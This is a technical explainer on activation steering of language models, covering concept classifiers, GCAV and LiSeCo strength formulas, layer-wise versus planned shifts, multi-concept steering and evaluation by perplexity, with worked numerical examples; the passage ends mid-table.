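# Choosing steering strength and layers from concept classifier probabilities

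## What is a concept classifier, and how is it used to steer a language model?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers the model computes while producing each word, without changing its trained parameters. Someone steering a model picks a concept, such as toxicity or positive sentiment, finds a direction in the space of those numbers that is associated with the concept, and shifts the numbers along that direction during generation. Much of the interest in the method comes from its efficiency. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), it usually needs less data than fine-tuning (further training that changes the parameters) and adds little computation when the model runs.

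Choosing how far to push is harder. Many methods use one fixed strength for every input. A smaller group trains a classifier to estimate, from the model's internal state, the probability that the concept is present. For each input, these methods then calculate the smallest push that brings the estimate to a chosen value. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a simple version, called GCAV (Generation with Concept Activation Vector), in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*.

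### Layers and activations

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the vector rather than replacing it, so at any depth the vector equals the token's original vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses those scores to choose the next token.

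An activation, written e, is the vector for one token after a given layer. Gaperon, the model examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers, so each token it processes has 32 activations, each a vector of 4,096 numbers.

Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, a vector that a researcher inserts at layer 13 stays in the sum and reaches all the later layers unless one of them cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components remove what earlier layers wrote. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last token is the only one whose activation can reflect the whole input. This makes it the natural choice when one activation has to represent a prompt. Activations also get longer with depth. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites measurements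 by Heimersheim and Turner in which the length of the residual stream vector grew exponentially over the layers of several models. Adding a vector of a given length may therefore change the activation drastically at an early layer and barely affect it near the end.

### Training the classifier

Steering relies on the observation that many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions in activation space. If toxicity does, activations from toxic and harmless text should fall mostly on opposite sides of a flat boundary, which a linear classifier can find.

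Zhang and colleagues start from a small set of contrasting prompts, about 100 pairs. For toxicity, one group carries prefixes that ask the model for toxic text and the other carries prefixes that ask for harmless text. For a topic such as "child", the contrast can be questions about adults. They run all the prompts through the model and store the activations after every layer, labelling those from the concept's side as positive and the others as negative. Then, at each layer separately, they fit a logistic regression:

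P = sigmoid(w·e + b)

Here w is a list of weights as long as the activation, b is a single number, and w·e means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The sum w·e + b is the logit, which can take any value. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−x)), converts the logit to a probability between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88, and a logit of −2 gives 0.12. Fitting means choosing w and b so that positive examples get high probabilities and negative examples get low ones. A model with 32 layers has 32 such concept classifiers (also called linear probes), each with its own weights.

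The points where P equals exactly 0.5 form the classifier's decision boundary, a flat surface through activation space. The weight vector w stands at right angles to this surface and points to the side where the concept is present. Dividing w by its own length gives the concept activation vector, or CAV:

v = w/||w||

The CAV, v, has length one, so it specifies only a direction. Adding a positive multiple of v to an activation raises the classifier's probability, and subtracting one lowers it. No other direction changes the logit faster per unit of distance.

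The meaning of the probability depends on how the training examples are labelled, and Zhang and colleagues tried two methods. GCAV-Input labels each prompt by its content, so a prompt from the toxic group counts as toxic. GCAV-Output also checks the model's reply, and keeps a prompt only if the reply shows the concept (for the positive group) or lacks it (for the negative group). For example, a model trained to be polite may answer an abusive prompt courteously. GCAV-Input would still label that prompt's activation as toxic, while GCAV-Output would discard the example. Zhang and colleagues define P as the probability that the output will relate to the concept. Strictly, only the GCAV-Output labels fit that definition; a classifier trained on GCAV-Input labels estimates something closer to the probability that the prompt is toxic.

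*LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) is closely related to GCAV and also fits one probe per layer. Its probes learn to predict a score for the input sequence, such as its toxicity rating, so it is closer to GCAV-Input in this respect.

With 200 activations in a space of 4,096 dimensions, some flat boundary will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are shuffled. Accuracy on the training prompts is therefore almost no evidence that the classifier has found the concept, so accuracy should be measured on new prompts.

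### From testing image classifiers to steering text

The CAV began as a diagnostic tool. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* to find out which human concepts an image classifier relies on, for example whether a network that recognises zebras depends on stripes. They train a linear classifier to distinguish the network's activations on pictures of striped things from its activations on random pictures. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. They then calculate the share of zebra pictures for which an infinitesimal step along that vector would raise the network's "zebra" score.

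Kim and colleagues also saw that any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a CAV. To guard against this, they retrained each CAV many times, typically 500, against different random pictures and discarded concepts whose results were inconsistent. Their test involves only an infinitesimal step, so they did not have to choose how far to move an activation.

Researchers later applied CAVs beyond images. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) mentions their use on classifiers of abusive language, and *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) estimates them for tables, text and models that combine text with images. Steering developed partly separately from CAVs. The Plug and Play Language Model (2020) used a classifier to change a language model's activations, but it had to find each change by back-propagation, which made generation slow.

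*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes a method, Activation Addition, that uses neither the classifier nor the search. It runs two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", through the model and subtracts one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer. It then multiplies the difference by a coefficient and adds the result to the activations of the user's prompt. GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with an insult when unsteered, and with a declaration of affection when steered with the "Love" minus "Hate" vector. Turner and colleagues chose the coefficient and the layer by trying different values.

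A single pair of prompts makes for a noisy direction. Contrastive Activation Addition, from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averages over hundreds of pairs instead. Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question with two different answer letters attached, one matching the behaviour of interest and one matching its opposite. The steering direction is the mean difference:

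mean difference = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

Taking the difference between the two averages is probably the most common way to get a steering direction, and it needs no classifier. This mean difference may point in a different direction from the CAV. It also has a different length, which makes coefficients from different papers hard to compare. A coefficient of 1 on a raw mean difference moves an activation by the full distance between the two averages, while a coefficient of 1 on a CAV moves it by one unit, which may be a tiny step at that layer.

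### One coefficient for every input

Panickssery and colleagues add the same multiple of the mean difference at every token position after the user's prompt. In symbols, fixed-coefficient steering replaces e with

e′ = e + ε·v

where v is the steering direction and ε, the steering strength, is the same for all inputs. On average this can work well. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, a multiplier of 1 raised the mean probability of the "corrigible" answer (the one that accepts correction by humans) from 0.57 to 0.83 over 50 test questions, and a multiplier of −1 lowered it to 0.45. Sycophancy behaved less neatly: its score went from 0.63 to 0.60 with the positive multiplier and to 0.56 with the negative one, so it fell both ways.

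A steering coefficient that works on average can fit individual inputs poorly. Suppose a toxicity classifier gives an insulting prompt a logit of 4 (a probability of 0.98) and a request for a bread recipe a logit of −3 (0.05), and each unit of movement against the CAV lowers the logit by 0.5. A coefficient of −6 then lowers both logits by 3. The insulting prompt ends at 1, a probability of 0.73, so the classifier still counts it as toxic. The recipe request, for which the right coefficient was zero, ends at −6, far below any sensible limit. Doubling the coefficient to −12 lowers the insulting prompt's probability to 0.12, but it also moves the recipe request twice as far from its original logit.

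Zhang and colleagues make this argument for GCAV, and others have reached it in different ways. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, warn that setting a feature to the same constant can have very different effects on different tokens and prompts. Cheng and Amo Alonso object that fixed-size methods intervene without checking whether the goal is already met. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, expect steering too strongly to push activations outside the range that the model normally produces, where text is more likely to become nonsense. Panickssery and colleagues had already restricted the range of their multipliers because larger ones made the text worse, in the judgement of both GPT-4 and human readers.

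GCAV calculates the steering strength, ε, from the classifier for each input, and sets it to zero when the probability already meets the target. This can only correct how far the activations move, so it does not help when the direction is wrong for an input. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes experiments by Tan and colleagues in which contrastive activation addition failed to steer many behaviours at any layer or strength, and shifted some in the opposite direction from the one intended.

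### Perplexity as a check on the text

Any steering method can reach its goal by wrecking the text, since gibberish is seldom toxic. Most studies watch for this with perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) gives the usual formula for a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens))

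A perplexity of 10 means that the scoring model's uncertainty about each token was, on average, about the same as in a choice among ten equally likely tokens. The scoring model is often different from the model that generated the text. Zhang and colleagues, for example, score the output of 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models with the 13-billion-parameter chat version. They report one figure for the prompt and continuation together, which they call perplexity, and another for the continuation alone, which they call fluency even though lower is better.

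High perplexity often accompanies incoherent text, but low perplexity is much weaker evidence of good text, because repetition is easy to predict. *Mirostat* (Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) found excessive repetition where perplexity was very low and incoherence where it was too high. *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured the perplexity of 2,786 passages from well-edited Wikipedia articles under GPT-2. The average was 412 for the original passages, and it fell to 4.8 when the last ten tokens of each were repeated twelve times, even though this made the text much worse. Short passages had much higher perplexity than long ones of the same quality, and in a related test, deleting the final punctuation mark raised the average from 169 to 280.

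These quirks affect steering results. On the most toxic prompts, one of the methods that Zhang and colleagues compared with GCAV often produced replies such as "What?" and "Me too". Its replies scored 385 on their fluency measure, against 127 for the unsteered model. They attributed the high scores to a lack of substance, but some of the gap may reflect how short the replies were. The opposite error is more worrying, because a steered model stuck in a loop can score better than an unsteered one. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) reports surprisingly low perplexity for this kind of looping output.

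Coherence ordinarily means more than predictability. Bhalla and colleagues define it as grammatical correctness, consistency and relevance to the prompt. They have a language model rate it and check those ratings against human ones. Counting how many of a text's two-, three- and four-word sequences are unique takes less compute and can supplement these ratings by catching repetitive loops, which get good perplexity scores.

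## How is the steering strength calculated from a target probability?

GCAV's choice of steering strength is a small geometry problem. To weaken a concept such as toxicity until its probability is no higher than a target, p0, Zhang and colleagues

minimise |ε| subject to P(e + ε·v) ≤ p0

where v is the CAV and ε is negative when the push goes against the concept. To strengthen a concept such as positive sentiment, they turn the condition round and require P(e + ε·v) ≥ p0. An exact formula solves both versions, so the method needs no trial and error while the model is running.

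### From a probability to a distance

The sigmoid always rises as the logit rises, so a limit on the probability is also a limit on the logit. The logit that corresponds to p0 is

s0 = ln(p0/(1 − p0))

For p0 = 0.9 this is about 2.197, and for 0.1 it is about −2.197.

Moving the activation by ε·v changes the logit from w·e + b to

w·(e + ε·v) + b = w·e + b + ε·||w||

because v = w/||w|| and w·w = ||w||². Each unit of distance along the CAV therefore changes the logit by ||w||, wherever the activation starts. To find how far to go, take the gap between the target logit and the current one and divide by that rate:

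ε = (ln(p0/(1 − p0)) − b − w·e)/||w||

Shifting the activation to this point is the smallest shift that reaches the target. Strength can't be negative, so if the activation already meets the condition, the smallest sufficient strength is ε = 0.

Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, a study of how to train probes for steering, put the formula and the zero case together in a form that is easy to program. To strengthen a concept, they use

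ε = max(0, (s0 − b − w·e)/||w||)

and to weaken it they replace max with min. The max and min keep the method from pushing an activation back towards the target when it is already safely past it.

The formula requires w and b to be in the activation's original units. Gao and colleagues standardise their activations before training the classifier, subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Before steering, they convert the classifier back to the original units: they divide each weight by its entry's standard deviation, then subtract from b the product of the new weights and the means. Skipping this step would give a strength in the wrong units and usually a wrong direction as well. Even with the right units, an overconfident classifier distorts ε, because the formula assumes that the classifier's probabilities are accurate.

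### Why no shorter shift exists

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that no shift in another direction can reach the target sooner.

Let d be any change to the activation, in any direction. It changes the logit by w·d. The inequality states that

|w·d| ≤ ||w||·||d||

with equality only when d is parallel to w. If the logit has to change by an amount Δ, then ||w||·||d|| must be at least |Δ|, so d must be at least |Δ|/||w|| long. The formula gives a shift of exactly that length. Every other shift that reaches the target is longer, because part of it runs parallel to the decision boundary, where movement uses up distance without changing the logit.

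Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) prove a matching result for any unit-length direction in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*. The shortest change that gives an activation a chosen component along such a direction is unique and runs along the direction itself. This also applies to the mean difference once it is scaled to length one, although the target is then a position along the direction, not a probability. "Shortest" refers to straight-line distance, and other distance measures can favour other directions.

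The same inequality also solves the reverse problem, which Cheng and Amo Alonso consider but did not test. Here the shift has a maximum length, and the goal is to lower the classifier's score as far as possible. The best solution is to move the full permitted distance directly against w (their printed solution has the opposite sign). Since the limit is the same for all inputs, so is the shift, which makes this fixed-coefficient steering along the CAV. A fixed coefficient therefore lowers the score as much as possible for a set amount of disturbance, whereas the minimal shift is the smallest disturbance that achieves a set classifier output.

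### A worked example

For example, a two-dimensional toxicity classifier might have w = (3, 4) and b = −2. The length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the CAV is v = (0.6, 0.8), and each unit of movement along it changes the logit by 5. The target probability is p0 = 0.1, which has a logit of −2.197.

The activation e = (2, 1) has a logit of 3·2 + 4·1 − 2 = 8, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9997. To reach the target probability of 0.1, the logit has to fall by 10.197, so ε = −10.197/5, or about −2.04. Adding −2.04·v moves the activation to about (0.78, −0.63), which gives the target probability. Changing only the first entry would require a shift of 3.40 for the same result, and changing only the second would require 2.55.

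A milder input needs less. The table gives the strengths for three activations at two different targets.

| Activation | Logit | Probability | ε for p0 = 0.1 | ε for p0 = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 8 | 0.9997 | −2.04 | −3.44 |
| (1, 0.5) | 3 | 0.95 | −1.04 | −2.44 |
| (0, −0.1) | −2.4 | 0.08 | 0 | −1.36 |

The activation (0, −0.1) already has a probability below 0.1, so it stays where it is until the target becomes stricter.

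Lowering the target probability from 0.1 to 0.0001 increases the shift for (2, 1) only from 2.04 to 3.44, because the logit is the logarithm of the odds. Each tenfold cut in the odds lowers the target logit by ln 10, about 2.3, which here adds 0.46 to the shift. A target probability of exactly 0 would require an infinite shift.

After steering to 0.1, the activations (2, 1) and (1, 0.5) have the same logit, −2.197, although their logits began 5 apart. A fixed coefficient would have kept that gap. Cheng and Amo Alonso show this in general by rewriting their shift as two operations, which remove the activation's component along w and replace it with a constant one. The rest of the activation, which is perpendicular to w, doesn't change. Two inputs that both miss the target therefore lose any difference in how strongly the classifier detects the concept, but keep all their other differences.

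Zhang and colleagues plotted the strengths that GCAV calculated for real prompts against the prompts' toxicity, and they claim only "a certain positive correlation". More toxic prompts tended to get stronger steering, as the formula would suggest.

### A lower and an upper bound

GCAV sets one limit per concept. LiSeCo, from Cheng and Amo Alonso, accepts two, so a user can ask for text that is somewhat negative but not extremely so. With a lower bound p_min and an upper bound p_max, there are three cases:

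- If P(e) is above p_max, the shift brings it down to p_max.
- If P(e) is below p_min, the shift brings it up to p_min.
- If P(e) is between them, the shift is zero.

In each of the first two cases the shift is

((ln(p/(1 − p)) − b − w·e)/||w||²)·w

with p set to the bound that the activation has crossed. This is the same vector as GCAV's ε·v. It has ||w||² in the denominator because it multiplies w, whose length is ||w||, whereas GCAV multiplies a vector of length one. (Cheng and Amo Alonso write their probes without the constant b, which only changes the size of the gap.) Their theorem also allows functions other than the sigmoid, provided that the function always rises or always falls, since it then has an inverse that turns a bound on the score into a bound on w·e.

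The proof can be understood geometrically. Activations whose logit equals the upper bound lie on a flat surface, and those whose logit equals the lower bound lie on a parallel one. The permitted region is the slab between them. Because w is perpendicular to both surfaces, the shortest path into the slab from a point outside it runs parallel to w and ends at the nearer surface.

With the example classifier and probability bounds of 0.1 and 0.9, the slab is 4.394/5, or about 0.88, thick. The activation (2, 1) now moves only 1.16, because it stops at the upper face. The activation (0, −0.1) has a logit of −2.4, which puts it slightly below the lower face, so it moves 0.04 in the opposite direction to reach that face.

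Cheng and Amo Alonso prove the theorem with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which are standard tests for the best solution under constraints. When applied to the logit, the bounds become the flat faces of a slab. The conditions require the shift to be perpendicular to the face it ends on, or zero if it does not have to reach one. Meeting these conditions does not guarantee an optimum in general, but it does here because the faces are flat and the shortest path to the slab is unique. The proof's final formulas print the score function where they need its inverse; the theorem in the main text has the correct version.

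A bound of 0 or 1 has no effect because a sigmoid never reaches either value. The range that Cheng and Amo Alonso found best for reducing toxicity and negativity, from 0 to 0.005, therefore only sets an upper limit. They also tried narrow ranges from 0.01 ± 0.01 to 0.99 ± 0.01, then scored the shifted activations with the same probes. The scores fell inside the requested ranges for all three models and all three tasks. This confirms that the algebra and the code work, but it is not evidence about the generated text, because a shift that follows the formula always produces a probe score in the requested range.

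The two bounds can also be equal, which fixes the classifier's output at one value. Cheng and Amo Alonso allow this in theory but warn that the scores of the generated text will not match that value exactly, because the classifier is imperfect and the computer rounds numbers.

### One forward pass

Before generation starts, the user chooses which layers to steer and stores one classifier for each. For every new token, the following then happens at the position of the last token:

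1. The layer computes its activation from whatever the previous layer passed on.
2. If the user chose this layer for steering, the program computes the logit with the layer's own classifier.
3. If the probability misses the target, the program calculates ε and adds ε·v to the activation. Otherwise it adds nothing.
4. The activation, shifted or not, goes on to the next layer.

The calculation repeats for the next token, with new logits and new strengths. Cheng and Amo Alonso recompute the shift this way during generation, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe GCAV's strength as specific to each input prompt and do not discuss how it changes from token to token.

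The order of the steps matters because a shift at one layer carries over to the next. Suppose the classifier at layer 11 has ||w|| = 4 and its logit would be 6 without steering. A target probability of 0.1 corresponds to a logit of −2.197, so reaching it would take a shift of (−2.197 − 6)/4, or about −2.05. But if a shift at layer 10 has already lowered the logit at layer 11 to 1, the shift needed is only about −0.80. If the program calculated all its strengths from an unsteered run, it would still apply the full −2.05 at layer 11, which would lower the logit to about −7.2, far below the target.

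A layer may also bring back some of the concept that an earlier shift removed, for example because attention copies information from toxic words earlier in the prompt. The next classifier's probability is then above the target again, so the program applies another shift.

The calculation takes little computing time. For activations of 4,096 numbers, each steered layer needs one dot product and, if the target is not yet met, one scaled addition, or about 8,000 multiplications per token. By comparison, a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers has more than 200 million parameters, and each token uses nearly all of them in a multiplication.

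Gao and colleagues applied GCAV's formula to four datasets about factual truth, hate speech, sarcasm and sentiment, using extreme target probabilities of 0.9999 to strengthen a concept and 0.0001 to weaken it. Depending on the dataset and direction, between 54% and 83% of the combinations of layer and prompt needed a shift. The rest were already past the target, which shows how confident such classifiers can be. Median strengths ranged from 3.6 to 12.4, but the 90th percentile was between 21 and 67, and the largest strength was 249.

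The largest shifts came mostly from layers 22 to 26. For steering towards non-hateful text, layer 26 had a median strength of 249, while the next highest was 35, at layer 13. Part of the reason is probably that activations get longer with depth, so the same change in logit can require a larger shift. The layer figures are rough, however. In six of the eight settings, the median and maximum are the same for every layer that Gao and colleagues list, which suggests that the figures come from very few prompts. Still, they show that the "minimal" strength for a given classifier and target can be large.

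### Why each layer gets its own problem

If several layers need shifts, Cheng and Amo Alonso begin by treating them as a joint problem. They want to minimise the sum of the squared lengths of all the shifts, which keeps the total disturbance as small as possible, while keeping every steered layer within its bounds. This is difficult because the layers are connected. The activation at layer 12 depends on the shift at layer 11, after the attention and feed-forward parts of layer 12 have transformed it.

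The standard approach to such problems is dynamic programming, which finds the best action for the last step first and then works backwards. This is impractical for a language model because the layers are highly nonlinear, so the joint problem has no closed-form solution. A numerical search could settle on a local optimum instead of the best overall plan, and it would need back-propagation through the model on every forward pass, as in the Plug and Play Language Model.

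Cheng and Amo Alonso therefore ignore the connection between layers and separately find, at each layer, the shortest shift that moves the incoming activation into the slab. Every steered layer still meets its bounds, because the program checks each activation after the earlier shifts have taken effect. However, this method doesn't guarantee that the total shift is as small as possible.

Solving for each layer's shift separately can make the sum of squared shifts larger than necessary. In a toy model with one number per layer, suppose the first activation is 3 and its upper limit is 2. The next layer doubles its input, and its output has an upper limit of 1. Solving each layer separately gives a shift of −1 at the first layer, which leaves 2. The next layer doubles this to 4, which needs a shift of −3, so the squared shifts add up to 1 + 9 = 10. Accounting for the doubling in advance gives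 a shift of −2 at the first layer, which leaves 1. The next layer doubles this to 2, which needs a shift of only −1. The total is then 4 + 1 = 5, half as much, and both limits are still met.

Cheng and Amo Alonso accept this loss, arguing that an exact minimum is not essential because the length of the shift is only a proxy for similarity to the original model. That seems reasonable if the excess is small, but they did not measure it. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) raises the related objection that LiSeCo's guarantees are local rather than global and that its stability over long generations is an open question. For example, a bound at layer 20 does not limit layer 21 unless layer 21 has its own bound.

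Skifstad and colleagues criticise layer-by-layer methods, including LiSeCo, because they adjust each activation without accounting for how the shift will affect later layers. Their method, Activation-LQR, tries to recover some of that planning by adapting the linear quadratic regulator, a classical method from control engineering. It approximates each layer as linear, using a matrix that describes how a small change in the layer's input changes its output. This makes it easy to work backwards from the last layer, and a single pass before generation starts gives a correction matrix for each layer. While the model runs, the program measures how far the activation is from its target along the concept direction, multiplies the direction by the correction matrix, and scales the result by that distance.

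A single set of matrices can serve all inputs only if the layers respond similarly to different text. Skifstad and colleagues compared the approximations from different prompts in Gemma-2-2B on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Similarity reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers but was around 0.5 in the middle layers, even for prompts on the same subject, so the planning is probably least accurate there.

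Unlike LiSeCo, Activation-LQR may leave an activation short of its target, because it balances distance from the target against the size of the shifts. Its target is also a chosen component along the mean difference, which can't be read directly as a probability.

The results suggest that planning helps. The closest comparison is between Activation-LQR and a simpler controller that has the same targets but no model of the layers. On Llama-3-8B, 5.14% of continuations were toxic without steering, 0.66% with the simpler controller and 0.12% with Activation-LQR. Perplexity was 6.74 without steering, 8.10 with the simpler controller and 8.35 with Activation-LQR, so the lower toxicity came with slightly less predictable text. Skifstad and colleagues do not list LiSeCo among their baselines, so whether it would gain as much from planning remains untested.

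### Steering several concepts at once

Users often want to control more than one concept, for example to make a reply formal, positive and about sport. Calculating each strength separately and adding the shifts works only if the concept directions are at right angles. Otherwise, each shift also changes the other classifiers' outputs.

GCAV handles this by calculating all the strengths together. Zhang and colleagues minimise the sum of the absolute strengths, subject to one condition for each concept: a minimum probability for concepts to add and a maximum for concepts to remove. Every classifier scores the activation after all the shifts. In terms of logits, the condition for adding concept i is

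w_i·e + b_i + ||w_i||·Σ ε_k (v_i·v_k) ≥ s_i

where the sum runs over all the concepts and s_i is the target logit for concept i. The product v_i·v_k is the cosine of the angle between two concept directions. It is 1 for a concept with itself, 0 for directions at right angles, and somewhere in between for concepts that partly overlap.

Suppose that two classifiers have weights of length one and a cosine of 0.5, and that both start with a logit of 0, a probability of 0.5. The aim is to raise the first concept to 0.9 without letting the second rise above 0.5. Used alone, the single-concept formula gives ε1 = 2.197. This gets the first concept to 0.9, but it also adds half as much, 1.099, to the second logit and takes that concept to a probability of 0.75. To meet both conditions, the strengths must satisfy

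ε1 + 0.5·ε2 = 2.197

0.5·ε1 + ε2 = 0

The solution is ε1 ≈ 2.93 and ε2 ≈ −1.46. The negative ε2 cancels the side effect on the second concept, but it also lowers the probability of the first, so ε1 has to be larger than 2.197.

Applying the single-concept formula to each concept in turn reaches the same result more slowly. After the first shift, a correction of −1.099 along the second direction returns the second concept's probability to 0.5 but lowers the first's to 0.84. Shifting the first concept again disturbs the second by a quarter as much as before. After enough rounds, the shifts along the two directions total 2.93 and −1.46.

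The more two concepts overlap, the farther the activation must move to separate them. At a cosine of 0.9, the same task needs strengths of about 11.6 and −10.4. These mostly cancel, so the activation moves only about 5.0, but that is still more than twice the distance for the first concept alone. If the two directions are identical, no combination of strengths can raise one classifier's logit without raising the other's.

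Because the pushes partly cancel, the sum of the strengths, which GCAV minimises, differs from the distance the activation moves. In the example with a cosine of 0.5, the strengths add up to 4.39, but the activation moves only 2.54. With two concepts, the smallest sum still gives the shortest combined shift, but with three or more it may not, because a push along one direction can help reach two other targets at once while also moving the activation in an unnecessary direction.

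Zhang and colleagues solve the problem with SLSQP, a general-purpose optimiser in the SciPy software library. There is only one unknown per concept, so the calculation stays small however long the activations are. SLSQP is a slightly odd choice because it is designed for smooth objectives, and an absolute value has a corner at zero, where the answer lies for any concept that needs no steering. A linear-programming solver would suit the problem better.

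To test the joint calculation, Zhang and colleagues steered the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat on three concepts at once: a sports topic, formality and sentiment. They gradually raised the target for sports while holding the other two fixed. Separate classifiers, trained on text rather than activations, rated the output for each concept. As the sports target rose, the replies became more relevant to sport, while formality and sentiment stayed fairly stable and improved slightly. With Activation Addition, relevance to sport hardly changed as the coefficient increased, but formality and sentiment varied a lot.

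Zhang and colleagues attribute the slight improvement to subject matter, saying that the replies became less negative and more formal as they moved from casual film reviews to discussions of sport. GCAV's conditions would permit this if the targets for formality and sentiment were minimum probabilities, as they are whenever GCAV adds a concept, because the calculation would not have stopped either probability from rising above its minimum.

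The test is encouraging, but it covers only one model and one set of three concepts, and the methods compared differ in two ways. GCAV used directions from trained classifiers and calculated the strengths jointly, while Activation Addition used differences between prompts and fixed coefficients. Activation Addition did not make the text more about sport even at higher strengths, which suggests that its sports direction was poor. Zhang and colleagues do not report a test of GCAV's directions with fixed coefficients, which would have shown how much of the advantage comes from the joint calculation.

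Other methods treat multiple concepts more simply. Skifstad and colleagues track a separate target for each concept in parallel and give examples of the resulting text. They assume that concept directions are nearly at right angles and report that this is accurate enough for steering. Cheng and Amo Alonso leave joint constraints to future work, but their slab picture extends to several concepts. Each concept adds a slab with two parallel faces, and the permitted region is where all the slabs overlap. The shortest path into that region may end at an edge where faces from two slabs meet, in which case its direction is a mixture of the two classifiers' weights.

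## Does reaching the target probability change the text as intended?

The formula for the steering strength guarantees where an activation ends up, but not what the model writes, because the shifted activation still has to pass through the remaining layers. The model then picks a token partly at random, and the process repeats for every later token. Activations can therefore reach the target probability at every steered layer while the model still produces toxic sentences.

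Cheng and Amo Alonso's lemma guarantees the effect on the text only if the probe's score for every possible activation equals the score of the text that the remaining layers would produce from it. This is a very strong condition because a linear probe's score depends only on w·e, so any two activations with the same w·e would have to lead to equally toxic text, however much they differed in other respects. Cheng and Amo Alonso accept that such conditions rarely hold, and they treat the effect on the text as a hypothesis to test.

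### How closely the text follows the target

The experiments applied LiSeCo to every layer after the eighth in Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2b and Mistral-7B. The tasks were to control toxicity, control negative sentiment, and make the model continue English prompts in Spanish. For toxicity and sentiment, an existing text classifier rated about 30,000 training texts per task, and the probes learned to predict its ratings from the activations. The same classifier rated the steered output. The toxicity and sentiment results therefore show whether controlling the activations also controls this classifier's ratings, but they can't reveal any errors in those ratings.

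The prompts were the first ten words of sentences from the same datasets. For toxicity and sentiment, Cheng and Amo Alonso kept only prompts that were harmless in themselves, and chose them so that half led the unsteered model to write toxic or negative text and half did not.

The probe scores fell within the requested range, as the algebra requires. Lowering the target also reduced the share of toxic, negative or English output in all three models and all three tasks, but the share did not equal the target. The range of shares that steering could produce depended on the task. It ran from 0 to 1 for language, was narrower for sentiment, and was narrowest for toxicity. Some toxic and negative text remained even at the most extreme targets.

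Part of the mismatch comes from comparing two different quantities. The target is a score for one activation, while the outcome is the share of texts that the scorer rates above 0.5. If steering gave every text a score of exactly 0.3, the share of toxic texts would be 0%, not 30%. With perfect control, the share would therefore jump from 0% to 100% as the target passed 0.5. This doesn't explain the toxic text that remained at the lowest targets, which Cheng and Amo Alonso attribute to a gap between reading a concept with a linear probe and controlling it with a linear shift.

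Probe accuracy doesn't predict which tasks were easier to steer. In the middle layers, accuracy was nearly 100% for language, about 90% for toxicity and a little over 80% for sentiment, yet sentiment was easier to steer than toxicity. The type of label doesn't explain the difference either, since language and toxicity both had labels at or near 0 and 1, but language was the easiest to steer and toxicity the hardest.

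LiSeCo also worked less well when the prompt already showed the unwanted attribute. For example, after an English prompt, Gemma often took several tokens to switch to Spanish, while Llama and Mistral tended to switch immediately. Cheng and Amo Alonso conclude that the method is better at preventing unwanted text than at stopping it once it has begun. Because they removed prompts that were already toxic or negative, their main results probably overstate how well LiSeCo would handle such prompts.

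### Unfamiliar text

A probe is trained on a particular collection of text, and its direction may represent something different in other kinds of text. Cheng and Amo Alonso trained the language probes on about 1,600 English and Spanish sentences from news, travel guides and textbooks. They then steered the models on 100 samples each of English poems, proceedings of the European Parliament and programming code, allowing a score of at most 0.005 for English. The table gives the average probability that the output was Spanish, according to a separate language classifier.

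| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2b | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training text | 0.987 | 0.913 | 0.988 |
| Poems | 0.987 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| European Parliament | 0.986 | 0.607 | 0.986 |
| Code | 0.889 | 0.287 | 0.931 |

Llama and Mistral performed well, and on code they often wrote the comments in Spanish. Gemma's average fell from 0.913 to 0.287. The formula works for any input, so Gemma's steered activations must have reached the target probability on code, as they did on familiar text. The average fell only because the activations had less effect on the generated text.

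One of Gemma's frequent errors was to write in another Romance language, such as French or Portuguese, instead of Spanish. A likely reason is that the probe was trained only on English and Spanish, so it didn't have to distinguish Spanish from French. Moving an activation far from the English side can therefore reach the target probability, whichever language the model then writes.

### The probability depends on how the classifier was trained

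A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match real frequencies. For example, about 80% of the activations it scores at 0.8 should have the concept. Accuracy doesn't test calibration, because it depends only on which side of the decision boundary each activation falls on. Two classifiers with the same boundary have the same accuracy but can give very different probabilities.

The example classifier from the previous section had w = (3, 4) and b = −2. Doubling both gives w = (6, 8) and b = −4. The boundary stays where it was, but every logit doubles, so probabilities on either side of it move closer to 0 or 1. Halving w and b instead moves them closer to 0.5. The table shows the steering strengths for the activation (2, 1).

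| Classifier | Length of w | ε for p0 = 0.5 | ε for p0 = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
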